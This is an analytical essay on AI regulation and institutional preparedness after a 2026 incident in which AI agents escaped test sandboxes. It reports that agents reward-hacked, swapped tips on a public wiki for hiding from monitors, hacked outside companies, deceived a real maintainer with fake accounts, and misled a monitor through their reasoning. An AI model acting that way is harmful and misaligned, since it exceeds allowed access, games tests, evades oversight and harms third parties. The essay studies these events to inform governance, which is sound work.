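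| Illinois safety act | In force from 2027, audits from 2028 | The other two laws | As California, plus yearly audits | Arguably not | Legislature |
| EU AI Act | In force in stages | ChatGPT's release | Assess risks; report serious incidents | Probably not | Commission can adjust which models it covers |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | House bill | No named incident | Report dangerous behavior and near misses | Very probably | Commerce Department can add categories |
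| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill | Export dispute, then the July attack | Be able to shut models down | Disputable | Homeland Security can adjust companies and models |
| Great American AI Act | House draft, June 2026 | No named incident | Address and disclose catastrophic risks | Depends on the final text | Congress |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | The July attack and an earlier order | Safety teams and outside auditors | Depends on the standards | White House and the companies |
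| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill | The July attack and older campaigns | Ban superintelligence, pause development | A pause might have prevented it | Congress |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | In force | Fake nudes of Texas teenagers | Remove intimate images within 48 hours | No | Congress |
| California SB 243 | In force | Teenage suicides | Protect chatbot users from self-harm | No | Legislature |

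Of the eleven, the two laws in force that followed harm to identifiable victims clearly meet the trigger condition for fixation. The Kill Switch Act meets it only if the export dispute prompted the draft, and the Accord and the superintelligence ban had several causes. Only SB 243 meets the copying condition, and only partly. None of the frontier bills copies the details of the July attack, and no law requires a particular kind of sandbox or bans message boards between agents.

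The omission condition applies to the whole body of law, and the result there is worse. As of December 2026, no American statute on frontier AI clearly requires a developer to report the theft of a model that has not yet hurt anyone, or a model's unauthorized escape from a test. Both were foreseeable when the states passed their laws, and the first federal bill to cover them properly has not become law. American law on frontier AI therefore fails the omission condition, and it has not met the other two.

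Lawmakers could still pass a statute focused narrowly on the attack. Fewer than five months have passed since it happened, and the NRC took five years to write its fire rule after Browns Ferry.

### Ways to change a rule before the next incident

A legislature can write a law that it or an agency will have to revisit. Rulemaking authority lets an agency change the details. An American agency usually publishes a proposed rule, collects comments and issues a final version, which a court can strike down if it goes beyond what the statute allows. A review clause requires an agency to study the law and recommend changes, but legislators decide whether to make them. A sunset clause sets a date when the law expires unless legislators renew it.

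California kept only a weak mechanism for updating its law. Its Department of Technology must make recommendations every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only on who counts as a frontier developer, who counts as a large one, and which models the law covers, not on the definition of a critical safety incident. The Office of Emergency Services can make rules only to accept an equivalent or stricter federal reporting system in place of the state's. In Illinois, the agency's first report with recommended updates isn't due until January 2029, two and a half years after the attack. Legislators in either state can act sooner but aren't required to.

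The Kill Switch Act has a similar limit. Its text provides for yearly updates to the definitions of covered companies and covered technology, but not to what counts as an incident. Roll Call, however, reported that a federal agency could decide which companies, models and incidents the bill covers. In the EU, the Commission can adjust which models fall under the strictest rules, but changing the definition of "serious incident" would require new legislation.

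Lawmakers have planned for AI models to become more powerful, but much less for them to fail in new ways. If the aim is to prepare for the next incident, the list of incidents is the part of the law that most needs to be easy to change.

New York does better because, from January 1, 2027, its new office can adopt rules to carry out the law and consider additional reporting duties that would help safety and transparency. The office could probably require reports of sandbox escapes and of thefts that cause no injury. Companies might challenge such a rule in court, arguing that legislators deliberately limited the definition to worse events. Moran's reporting bill would leave less room for that argument because it expressly lets the Commerce Department add new categories.

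None of these state laws or House bills has an expiry date for its main duties, although Dickinson and Frazier recommended one. A sunset clause would force legislators to reconsider a law even if nothing had gone wrong lately. But a good law could also lapse because legislators were busy or a few quiet years had made it seem unnecessary. A fixed yearly review by an agency with the power to act avoids that risk and makes officials look at the whole subject when no single incident is in the news.

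### Old laws applied to the July attack

Government lawyers are using existing law. California's suit against OpenAI argues that the attack was foreseeable and the safeguards inadequate, which doesn't require showing that 50 people might have died. CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

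The FTC is relying on its general power over unfair or deceptive practices, which is far older than AI. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. The unfairness standard can't be tied too closely to a past AI failure because it has no technical details to go out of date. But it fits the July attack imperfectly, because the immediate victim was another company. A deception claim might work better if investigators found that a developer had misled customers about its safeguards.

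On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits also sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's unfair business practices law, according to Claims Journal. They want a court to block further development of the most advanced models, citing company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity.

These cases could produce narrow rules even though the legal standards are broad. A judge's order to change a company's conduct normally has to be tied to the violation proved in court. If California wins, an order against OpenAI might well specify how the company must isolate its agents and monitor its tests. That order would probably be more specific to the incident than any statute passed so far, and it would bind only OpenAI.

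## How far new AI failures resemble earlier ones

In the earlier example, a rule fitted to the last incident beat a general measure only if failures of that kind made up more than about 22% of future harm. By December 2026, AI agents had overstepped their limits often enough to allow a rough estimate of that share, but the estimate depends heavily on which incidents count as the same kind.

### Cheating before July

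The July attack grew out of reward hacking, a behavior researchers already knew well, which means getting a good score in a way the test's designers didn't intend. OpenAI calls it a long-standing problem and cites its own work on it from a decade ago. METR had reported such cheating months before the attack. It also tried to measure how long GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, could work on its own. According to Fortune (2026), the model tried to cheat so often that METR couldn't be confident in the result.

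OpenAI's technical report suggests that training made the cheating worse. One agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software found the original and copied it. The reward it received made similar behavior more likely later. Cheating rose over the training runs that led to the models in the attack. Impossible tasks also contributed. Of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, 198 had never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

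The separate parts of the attack had also appeared earlier. On May 8 an agent with a task it couldn't finish tried to reach the internet and failed. On May 13 another agent looked for a missing file on Hugging Face's website. By the end of May agents had left each other notes and got online without permission.

One precursor did not become public until September. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents spent about two months using a nearly abandoned German programming wiki to swap tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by agents. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a way for the others to find a backup page. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it. Volunteers then kept finding more sites where agents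 had gathered, according to *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026).

The wiki episode makes the July attack look much less like an isolated event. It also shows that the public record was misleading that month, because it contained no earlier case of agents organizing on a website.

### Who had warned OpenAI

According to a New York Times report from September 29, partly reproduced in Marcus (2026), *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, two OpenAI employees had also raised concerns. Months before the attack, they emailed top executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

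The Times saw the messages, so the warning is well supported, but the claim that nothing changed rests on the two employees, who spoke anonymously. Marcus, who says he has warned of such an event for three years, calls for OpenAI's management to be replaced. The employees' warning was less specific than his headline suggests. In the passage he reproduces, they worried about weak monitoring and did not predict an attack on another company. An executive who took them seriously would have improved monitoring in general, which would have helped against many kinds of failure.

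The wiki story is more disputed. Employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but didn't say in its first statement when it had found out.

### Similar failures elsewhere

On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described how Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during hacking tests. A later search found a fourth case from January 2026, six months before the Hugging Face attack. If Anthropic had noticed it then, the case could have served as a warning to the whole industry.

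In all four cases the prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open. The outcomes varied:

- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code that 15 outside systems installed.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It recognized that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it.
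- An internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped once it realized they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried to abandon its task and couldn't.

Anthropic first described these as closer to operational failures, because the models kept saying they were in a simulation. In September it concluded instead that the models had been reckless, reading the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

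Meta and OpenAI reported similar break-ins. The Record traced these and Anthropic's to Irregular, a company that builds hacking tests for AI developers. This OpenAI break-in was separate from the Hugging Face attack. In September, the Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. In October, a testing firm's agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

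The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, had its own incident while testing Mythos 5. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations during a routine hacking test. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. In a statement reported by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute said it had never before seen unprompted deception "of this severity" against a real person. A government institute had little reason to stage a publicity stunt, though some commentators had wondered whether the companies' disclosures were stunts.

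| Case | Agents involved | Access to the internet | What set it apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German wiki | Thousands, sharing tips | Enough to edit a public site | Agents organized in public view |
| Hugging Face attack | About 700, cooperating | Agents broke out | A coordinated attack on a company |
| Anthropic's four cases | One at a time | Open by mistake | No cooperation or concealment |
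| AISI's test | More than one | Allowed on purpose | Deception of a real person |

In each case, agents overstepped the limits of a test while trying to complete it. But a rule requiring developers to isolate hacking tests from the internet would not have covered AISI's test, which included internet access by design. A rule against agents cooperating would not have applied to any of Anthropic's four cases.

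### One mistake or several

Several of these incidents may be the same one. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that the later disclosures involving its tests all go back to a problem in a single test scenario, which a customer first reported on July 30. Irregular says it fixed the problem before anyone went public. Irregular benefits from a low count, but the companies' accounts broadly fit its explanation.

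Irregular's argument covers only the open connection. Separately trained models from at least three developers then used that connection to attack real systems. So although the faulty setup was a single event, the models' behavior is evidence of a tendency shared by several companies' models.

The tendency may have different causes at different companies. OpenAI found that cheating grew during training. Anthropic looked for signs that training had encouraged the biased reasoning, but found that the reasoning did not become more common over the training runs and could not identify a single cause. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations that trace misbehavior to particular training runs and check whether the developer's fix addresses the cause. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Anthropic has agreed to an extendable eight-week investigation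 by METR, while METR's team had six days at OpenAI's offices.

The way companies found these cases also makes the latest kind of failure look more dominant than it is, because after July they searched for the kind that had just been in the news. Anthropic's widest search covered about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious as the first four. But its first stage looked for signs of internet access, so it would probably have missed an agent that sabotaged work inside the company without going online.

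Repeats of exactly the same failure should also become rarer as companies fix their systems. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the test really was a simulation. But the Epoch AI case came after three months of publicity about agents attacking outsiders, so the fixes had not reached everyone.

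### What the incident databases show

Public databases hold far more cases. The best known, the AI Incident Database, relies mostly on news reports. Recent studies show that such records provide little evidence about whether failures repeat.

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, compared 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 with nine provisions of the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary American risk framework. In 77.1% of cases, they found no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires. Companies' own monitoring detected only 24 of the incidents, while journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts revealed the other 456. Companies at least partly met the Act's monitoring requirement in 87.5% of the incidents they detected themselves, compared with 5.3% of the rest.

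That last gap is partly an artifact of how the cases were coded. Software coded each case by searching for keywords, and for this requirement the coding also depended on how the incident came to light. An incident that a company found itself was therefore likely to count as monitored. The sample begins four years before the EU adopted the AI Act, so many of the companies could not have been breaking it.

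The study doesn't measure whether failures repeat, but its screening offers a clue. The researchers removed 555 of 1,123 relevant records, about half, because they involved malicious use or misinformation. No rule on runaway agents would have prevented those incidents, and most were probably much less serious than what legislators fear from frontier models.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats a type of incident like a disease that can pass through six phases, from no recorded cases, through rapid expansion, to cases that are rare and under control. The paper tries this approach on 75 incidents with self-driving cars and 296 with deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video).

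Self-driving incidents jumped after fatal crashes in 2016 and 2018 and fell back within a year, while deepfake incidents rose to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there for the remaining 43 months of data. The researchers' explanation is that a few identifiable companies run self-driving cars and can be made to stop, while anonymous users around the world already have copies of deepfake software. Runaway agents currently resemble the self-driving case, since only a few companies run the most capable ones. If equally capable models become free to download, runaway agent failures could persist as deepfake incidents have.

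The study also includes a rare check on the database itself. California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision, so Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the database's record. The correlation was only 0.123. They then assigned each month to a phase using each source separately, and the two sources agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa expresses this as the share of the possible improvement over chance:

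kappa = (15.3% − 9.7%) ÷ (100% − 9.7%) ≈ 0.06

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The study has errors. It gives the comparison period as 85 months, but January 2019 to February 2025 is only 74. Still, the correlation is so weak that press coverage is almost certainly a poor guide to how often failures happen.

A count also needs a denominator, such as miles driven. For agents, the closest example is Anthropic's first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts in which a model could have reached the internet during a hacking test. It found three incidents involving six separate runs, or about one run in 23,500. The rate is approximate because the search missed some transcripts. A regulator with such figures from every developer could tell whether a drop in incidents came from safer agents or just from fewer tests.

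Even a complete list of incidents would be hard to count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) found that databases and laws differ on whether an event that almost caused harm is an incident. It also lists as unsolved whether a recurring failure should count once or many times. For instance, the OECD's entry *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) combines the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, although they had different causes and victims.

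Categories also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues note that a scheme based on the AI methods of ten years ago would now put most incidents under "other". Categories for responses to incidents have needed updating too. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) took 9,705 entries from three databases and sorted the reported responses, starting from an existing list of ways to reduce AI risk. Between 37% and 42% of the labels fell into types the researchers had to add, such as lawsuits and denials. The study used one news article per entry and examined responses rather than causes, so its result doesn't show that the failures were new.

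All these databases miss incidents that companies keep private. The European Commission had received a report from OpenAI about the German wiki, but the public learned of the episode from Reuters. Anthropic did not notice its January case in its own files for months. So the public record probably understates how often the same failure has already happened, especially inside companies.

### Has any failure been completely new?

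A failure can be foreseeable even when it is the first of its kind, as the Hugging Face attack was. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of agents attacking someone without authorization. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers saw it as the first real example of something researchers had long worried about.

Anthropic's cases come closer to a surprise. The company did not anticipate them in its tests before release because it had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and had no solution within its limits. One of the monitors Anthropic tested later would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Yet Anthropic says it had already seen milder forms of the same behavior. In a simulated business, for example,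 Claude Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices after calling the practice unethical.

Anthropic's view that these are not "categorically new failure modes" could be self-serving, since a familiar problem sounds more manageable. But that view also makes the company look worse for not preventing them, and the earlier examples are specific enough to be credible.

People had already described every kind of failure in these cases. In Murray's terms, agents that break the rules of a test look more like warfare in the 1920s, when early forms of the next war's methods were already visible, than warfare before 1914. This evidence is limited because a record of past incidents can't contain a kind of failure that hasn't happened yet. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal quoted by Nolan, expects the next incident to be different because the AI will be smarter. Sidhu and colleagues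 list forecasting new kinds of failure as an open problem.

### The evidence against the 22% line

Applying Laplace's method to real cases again starts with one imaginary incident for each of ten kinds of failure. A cautious count for 2026 adds five real ones: the German wiki, the Hugging Face attack, the faulty Irregular test, AISI's test and the Epoch AI case. If all five are the same kind, "agents overstep the limits of a test", that kind has six of the fifteen incidents, or 40%, well above the 22% line. A rule fitted to the whole group would then beat the general measure even if it prevented only a little more than half of the repeats.

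If the kind is instead defined as "agents get online from a test that was meant to be isolated", only the Hugging Face attack and the Irregular test clearly belong, and the share is three of fifteen, or 20%, just below the threshold. The numbers are so small that one incident can reverse the answer. If Google's case was a separate escape from an isolated test, the share becomes four of sixteen, or 25%, and the narrow rule is better after all.

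These are shares of incidents, but the 22% line is a share of harm, and the incidents so far have done little harm. As an invented example, suppose that 60 of the next 100 serious failures are agents overstepping a test, 38 are other failures that each do the same amount of damage, and two are attacks with an engineered pathogen that each do 100 times as much. Agents overstepping tests would then cause 60 of 298 units of harm, or about 20%, which is below the line even though these failures made up most of the incidents.

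## What lets an institution prepare for a failure it has not yet had

An institution preparing for a failure that has never happened has no such incidents to count, so it has to find its weak points some other way. The history of armed forces and regulators suggests six conditions that help: testing ideas until they fail, careers that reward such work, a separate unit that reviews small events, protected reporting of near misses, room for dissent, and the power to act on a warning before harm occurs. Each has worked in some cases and failed in others.

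### Testing ideas until they fail

The best example is the US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island. After leading American naval forces in European waters during the First World War, Admiral William Sims became its president and used war games to give officers practice in making decisions. They moved miniature fleets against each other, with Blue as the United States and Red as the enemy. Murray considers honest "red teaming" central to these games, meaning that the people playing the enemy really tried to win. The aim was to push an idea until it failed, with little effort to confirm what officers already believed.

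In the early 1920s nobody knew what aircraft carriers would be good for. A group of students told Captain Harris Lanning, who ran the tactics department, that there must be better methods and that they meant to find them. Lanning backed them and let them use aircraft almost as they liked, as long as the aircraft did only what aviators said real ones could do.

The games showed that carriers fight differently from battleships. Battleships fire in a steady stream and can keep shifting their guns to whichever enemy ships survive. A carrier's aircraft leave together, attack, and then must return to refuel and rearm, so the carrier delivers its force in pulses. The strength of each pulse depends on how many aircraft the carrier can launch at once.

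Suppose, for illustration, that it takes 40 aircraft to disable an enemy carrier. Two carriers that can launch 14 aircraft each send 28, and probably disable nothing. If they can launch 48 each, they send 96, enough to disable two enemy carriers before either of those has launched any aircraft. When aircraft attack in pulses, the side that strikes first with enough of them may never face a counterattack.

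According to Murray, the US Navy did not yet have an operational carrier at the end of 1923, when officers played a war game in which Blue had five carriers and Red had four. Blue launched 200 aircraft and damaged Red's carriers and one of its battleships. The officers concluded that a fleet should concentrate its strikes, have a proper plan for air defense, and attack the enemy's carriers first.

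These lessons reached real ships because the people who learned them in the games took them to sea. Joseph Reeves took the senior course at Newport in 1923, then ran the tactics department and supervised the games of 1924–25. In 1925 he went to sea with the navy's first carrier, the *Langley*, and within a year raised the number of aircraft it could operate in simulated combat from 14 to 48. The crew learned to use arresting cables, invented crash barriers and began parking aircraft on the deck. In an exercise in early 1929, a newer carrier, the *Saratoga*, left the main fleet and caught the defenders of the Panama Canal by surprise. Newport instructors often umpired these exercises and used the results to change the next games at the college.

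The navy still forgot some of what it had learned. In an exercise in the early 1930s, the attackers successfully struck the fleet in its base at Pearl Harbor, where Japan surprised it in 1941. A game can test only the assumptions its designers are willing to question, and the navy's games did little to correct a common American belief that the Japanese were poor fighters. Murray blames that belief for the navy's humiliating defeat at Savo Island.

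AI developers and government institutes work hard to make models fail in tests, but they seem to do much less to find out whether laws and emergency plans would fail. Mengesha proposes a "Scenario Response Registry" to help find such weaknesses. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's control but can't improve itself. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan in advance, stating what would make them act and what they would do. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans, and use drills to update the scenarios. Companies might have to post a bond that they would lose if they didn't act as promised.

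Even a one-day game would help legislators working on a bill. Replaying the July 2026 attack would probably have shown the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act that a kill switch does little for a company that hasn't noticed the problem.

### Experiments on imagined failure

Historians remember Newport partly because the navy later won, so controlled studies are a useful check on whether such methods help. The best-known technique is the premortem. Before a team carries out a plan, its members imagine that the plan has already failed and write down why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularized it in a 2007 article, where he claimed that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes.

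That claim overstates the research behind it. In experiments published in 1989, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington compared how people explained events that were certain or uncertain, and in the past or the future. People gave longer and more concrete explanations when they treated an event as certain. Whether it was in the past or the future made no difference. The experiments measured the kind and number of reasons people gave, but not whether the reasons were right.

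In 2010, Klein, Beth Veinott and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 people to assess a plan for a flu epidemic. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who criticized it in other ways, such as listing pros and cons. The drop in confidence is useful if planners are usually overconfident, but a team can also lose confidence in a good plan.

The closest laboratory equivalent to a red team is the devil's advocate, a person told to argue against the group. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that groups produced more original ideas when they faced someone who sincerely disagreed than when someone was assigned to disagree. This suggests that a regulator would benefit more from hiring outsiders who believe its rules are bad than from asking a loyal official to play the critic.

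In scenario planning, people work through several detailed futures rather than one forecast. Shardul Phadnis and colleagues tested the method in 2015 on experienced practitioners who were judging long-range investments. Using several scenarios made them favor more flexible options, though it did not make them more or less confident overall. In AI law, the flexible option would be something like letting a regulator change the list of reportable incidents by rule.

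All of these effects are on people's ideas, confidence or preferences during a short task. The experiments don't show how many real failures an organization would avoid by using the techniques, and that number may be small. The techniques may still be worth using, because a premortem on a draft law would take a committee only an afternoon.

### Careers that reward the work

Between the wars, both studying and teaching at the Naval War College in Newport helped an officer's career. Virtually every notable American admiral of the Second World War had graduated from the college, and Raymond Spruance, one of the most important, had taught there twice. Teaching there later stopped helping officers' careers. Professors told Murray that only one future admiral had taught there in the previous forty years.

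The Army Air Corps also sent many of its future leaders to teach at its own school, but the doctrine they developed there, bombing without control of the air, failed in 1943. Unlike the navy, the airmen had no practical way to test their theory before combat. A career path for studying future failures probably works only where someone can show that the ideas it produces are wrong.

The UK AI Security Institute is the clearest example of such a career path in AI. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the government set it up in 2023, and its researchers have studied more than 30 frontier systems, including their abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology. The institute advises and tests, but it does not write or enforce rules.

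Its American counterpart shows how easily priorities can shift. The Commerce Department's US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 to test their models before and after release. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A researcher deciding whether to spend ten years there studying unlikely disasters would probably take the removal of "safety" from the name into account.

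Agencies that enforce AI law offer even less incentive to specialize in AI failures. California's Office of Emergency Services mostly deals with wildfires, floods and earthquakes, so an ambitious official there has little reason to become an expert on how AI agents fail.

### A separate unit for small events

People who approved an activity are poorly suited to investigate it, because they may find that their own approval was the mistake. This is the argument for separating investigators from regulators, as Canada did in aviation. AI has no general licensing system, so the practical question is whether anyone outside a company reviews its small failures.

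Outside review can help before it begins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's staff came across the transcripts containing its fourth break-in, which their first search had missed, while preparing material to share with METR.

Anthropic and the UK institute each investigated the institute's own incident and published their analyses on the same day in October. In the worst run, Claude Mythos 5 sent malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. Nobody was harmed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 test runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations.

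In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulations for the institute. The model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise, but its arguments for this were bad. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly. The researchers recommend that testers count bad behavior as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation.

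Newer models behaved better in the same situation, but Anthropic's and the institute's investigations disagree on whether the cause is better training or greater awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If Anthropic had been the only investigator, the public might have heard only one explanation.

Research on "high-reliability organizations" also supports paying close attention to small errors. Starting in the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants that had remarkably few accidents, and found that their staff treated minor slips as signs of something worse. But the researchers had chosen organizations that were doing well, and unsafe ones might have the same habits. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan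 examined the American nuclear arsenal, which looked like a model of reliability, and found many near-accidents.

In a later, better-designed field study, Timothy Vogus and Kathleen Sutcliffe surveyed 1,685 nurses in 125 hospital units and compared their answers with each unit's record over the following six months. Units that scored higher on habits such as discussing mistakes had fewer reported medication errors and falls. The study did not assign those habits at random, so better-run units may simply have had both better habits and safer patients.

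### Protected reports of near misses

NASA, which doesn't regulate aviation, runs the confidential system through which American pilots report near misses, and it removes names from the reports. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and files a report within ten days, the aviation regulator normally imposes no penalty. This gives pilots a strong reason to report incidents that would otherwise have gone undiscovered.

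A near miss can also teach people the wrong thing. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people, including some who worked for NASA, to judge the manager of a spacecraft project. Participants rated a manager whose project had escaped disaster by luck about as highly as one whose project had gone well. So a reporting system needs analysts who ask how close each event came to disaster, because most people will see only that nothing happened.

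Report counts are also hard to interpret. When Amy Edmondson compared eight hospital units in the 1990s, the better-led units had higher recorded rates of medication errors, most likely because their nurses were more willing to report mistakes. The same problem weakens Vogus and Sutcliffe's result, because a unit that hides its errors looks safe. If a future AI agency receives 400 reports from one company and three from another, it should probably visit the second company first.

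Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for near misses in AI, although such systems are standard in mature high-risk industries. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A system that relies only on automatic monitoring would therefore miss many incidents.

Some organizations disclose their security problems voluntarily. In August, METR (2026) described two. Attackers stole a key for running public AI models in March, and in May others tried and failed to reach internal data through a part of its systems that METR had left open by mistake. Neither attack did much damage, but METR treated both as near misses and spent more on security. A reporting law should encourage this behavior, because companies with competitors and lawyers have less reason to do the same. Moran's reporting bill would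 protect companies that did, but it has not passed.

### Room for dissent

From 1927 to 1932, George Marshall, later the US Army's chief of staff, helped run the Infantry School at Fort Benning, Georgia. An observer described officers there disagreeing about military education regardless of rank, the kind of argument that Gamelin's order discouraged in France. Fifty future generals of the Second World War taught under Marshall, and 150 more attended the school. But one tolerant school couldn't make up for the US Army's other handicaps.

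Dissenters also need somebody senior to listen. Lanning's students at Newport were given miniature fleets to command, but the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about weak monitoring before the July attack say no new security measures followed. California's law protects whistleblowers at frontier companies, which makes speaking up less risky but doesn't require anyone to act on what they hear.

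### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 is the closest AI governance has come to an outside unit with deep access. METR studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because AI that improves AI might leave very little time to react to a new danger. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the study from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on computing power, staffing, test scores and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

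METR mainly used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. Overall, METR judged that progress was about twice as fast as before, and it guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

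A reader can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. That is a fair reason if one is worried about a race, but it would also be convenient for a company with something to hide. METR could publish its broad conclusions freely and listed which kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so the public knows roughly how much is missing.

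The private evidence changed the message. In its August risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version with a central estimate just below two and an admission that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

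METR (2026) raised a related concern in its May review of an earlier Anthropic report, objecting that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration and relied on a weak staff survey. An outside reviewer had pointed to the right question about six months before the detailed answer appeared.

Evaluators could reduce the secrecy problem by giving an unredacted copy of the report to a government agency that is bound to keep it confidential. The agency could then check the evidence without helping Anthropic's rivals, as long as it did keep the report secret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants Congress to get the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

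### The teams and auditors due by December 31

Anthropic has started early on its White House Accord pledge to use outside auditors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture and has talked to Hugging Face. It wants evaluators to hold no equity in the companies they examine.

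The Accord also promises internal safety teams, but these are a weaker safeguard than they sound. OpenAI already had a team that noticed its agents' behavior in May, but it had no way to make the people running the July tests pay attention. An outside auditor who could go directly to the board would be more useful than another group of engineers reporting to the manager whose launch they might delay.

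Auditors also need standards to audit against. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" assumes more mature science than exists. There are no settled ways to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and it is hard to tell whether companies have trained their models to do well on the existing tests. An accountant can compare a company's books with agreed standards, but an AI auditor in January 2027 will often have to invent the standard, and two honest auditors may invent different ones. Cotra proposes that companies publish more of the evidence itself, so that outsiders can argue about it and standards can develop.

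### Power to act on a warning

Knowing about a danger doesn't help much without the money or authority to deal with it. War games at Newport showed as early as 1921 that a war across the Pacific would require ships to refuel and resupply at sea. The navy lacked the money to work out how for most of the next two decades, but it already had the idea when the money came.

The UK institute did better with its own incident because it controlled the tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran and rethought their design. The institute resumed most of its testing around the end of September, about two months after the incident. These changes cover more than the fake accounts behind the incident, so the repair was broader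 than the one OpenAI made in early July.

The institute has no such power over companies. In September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had done so, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). But the institute tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. Testing that companies can skip will probably miss the models that matter most, because companies in a hurry have the strongest reason to skip it.

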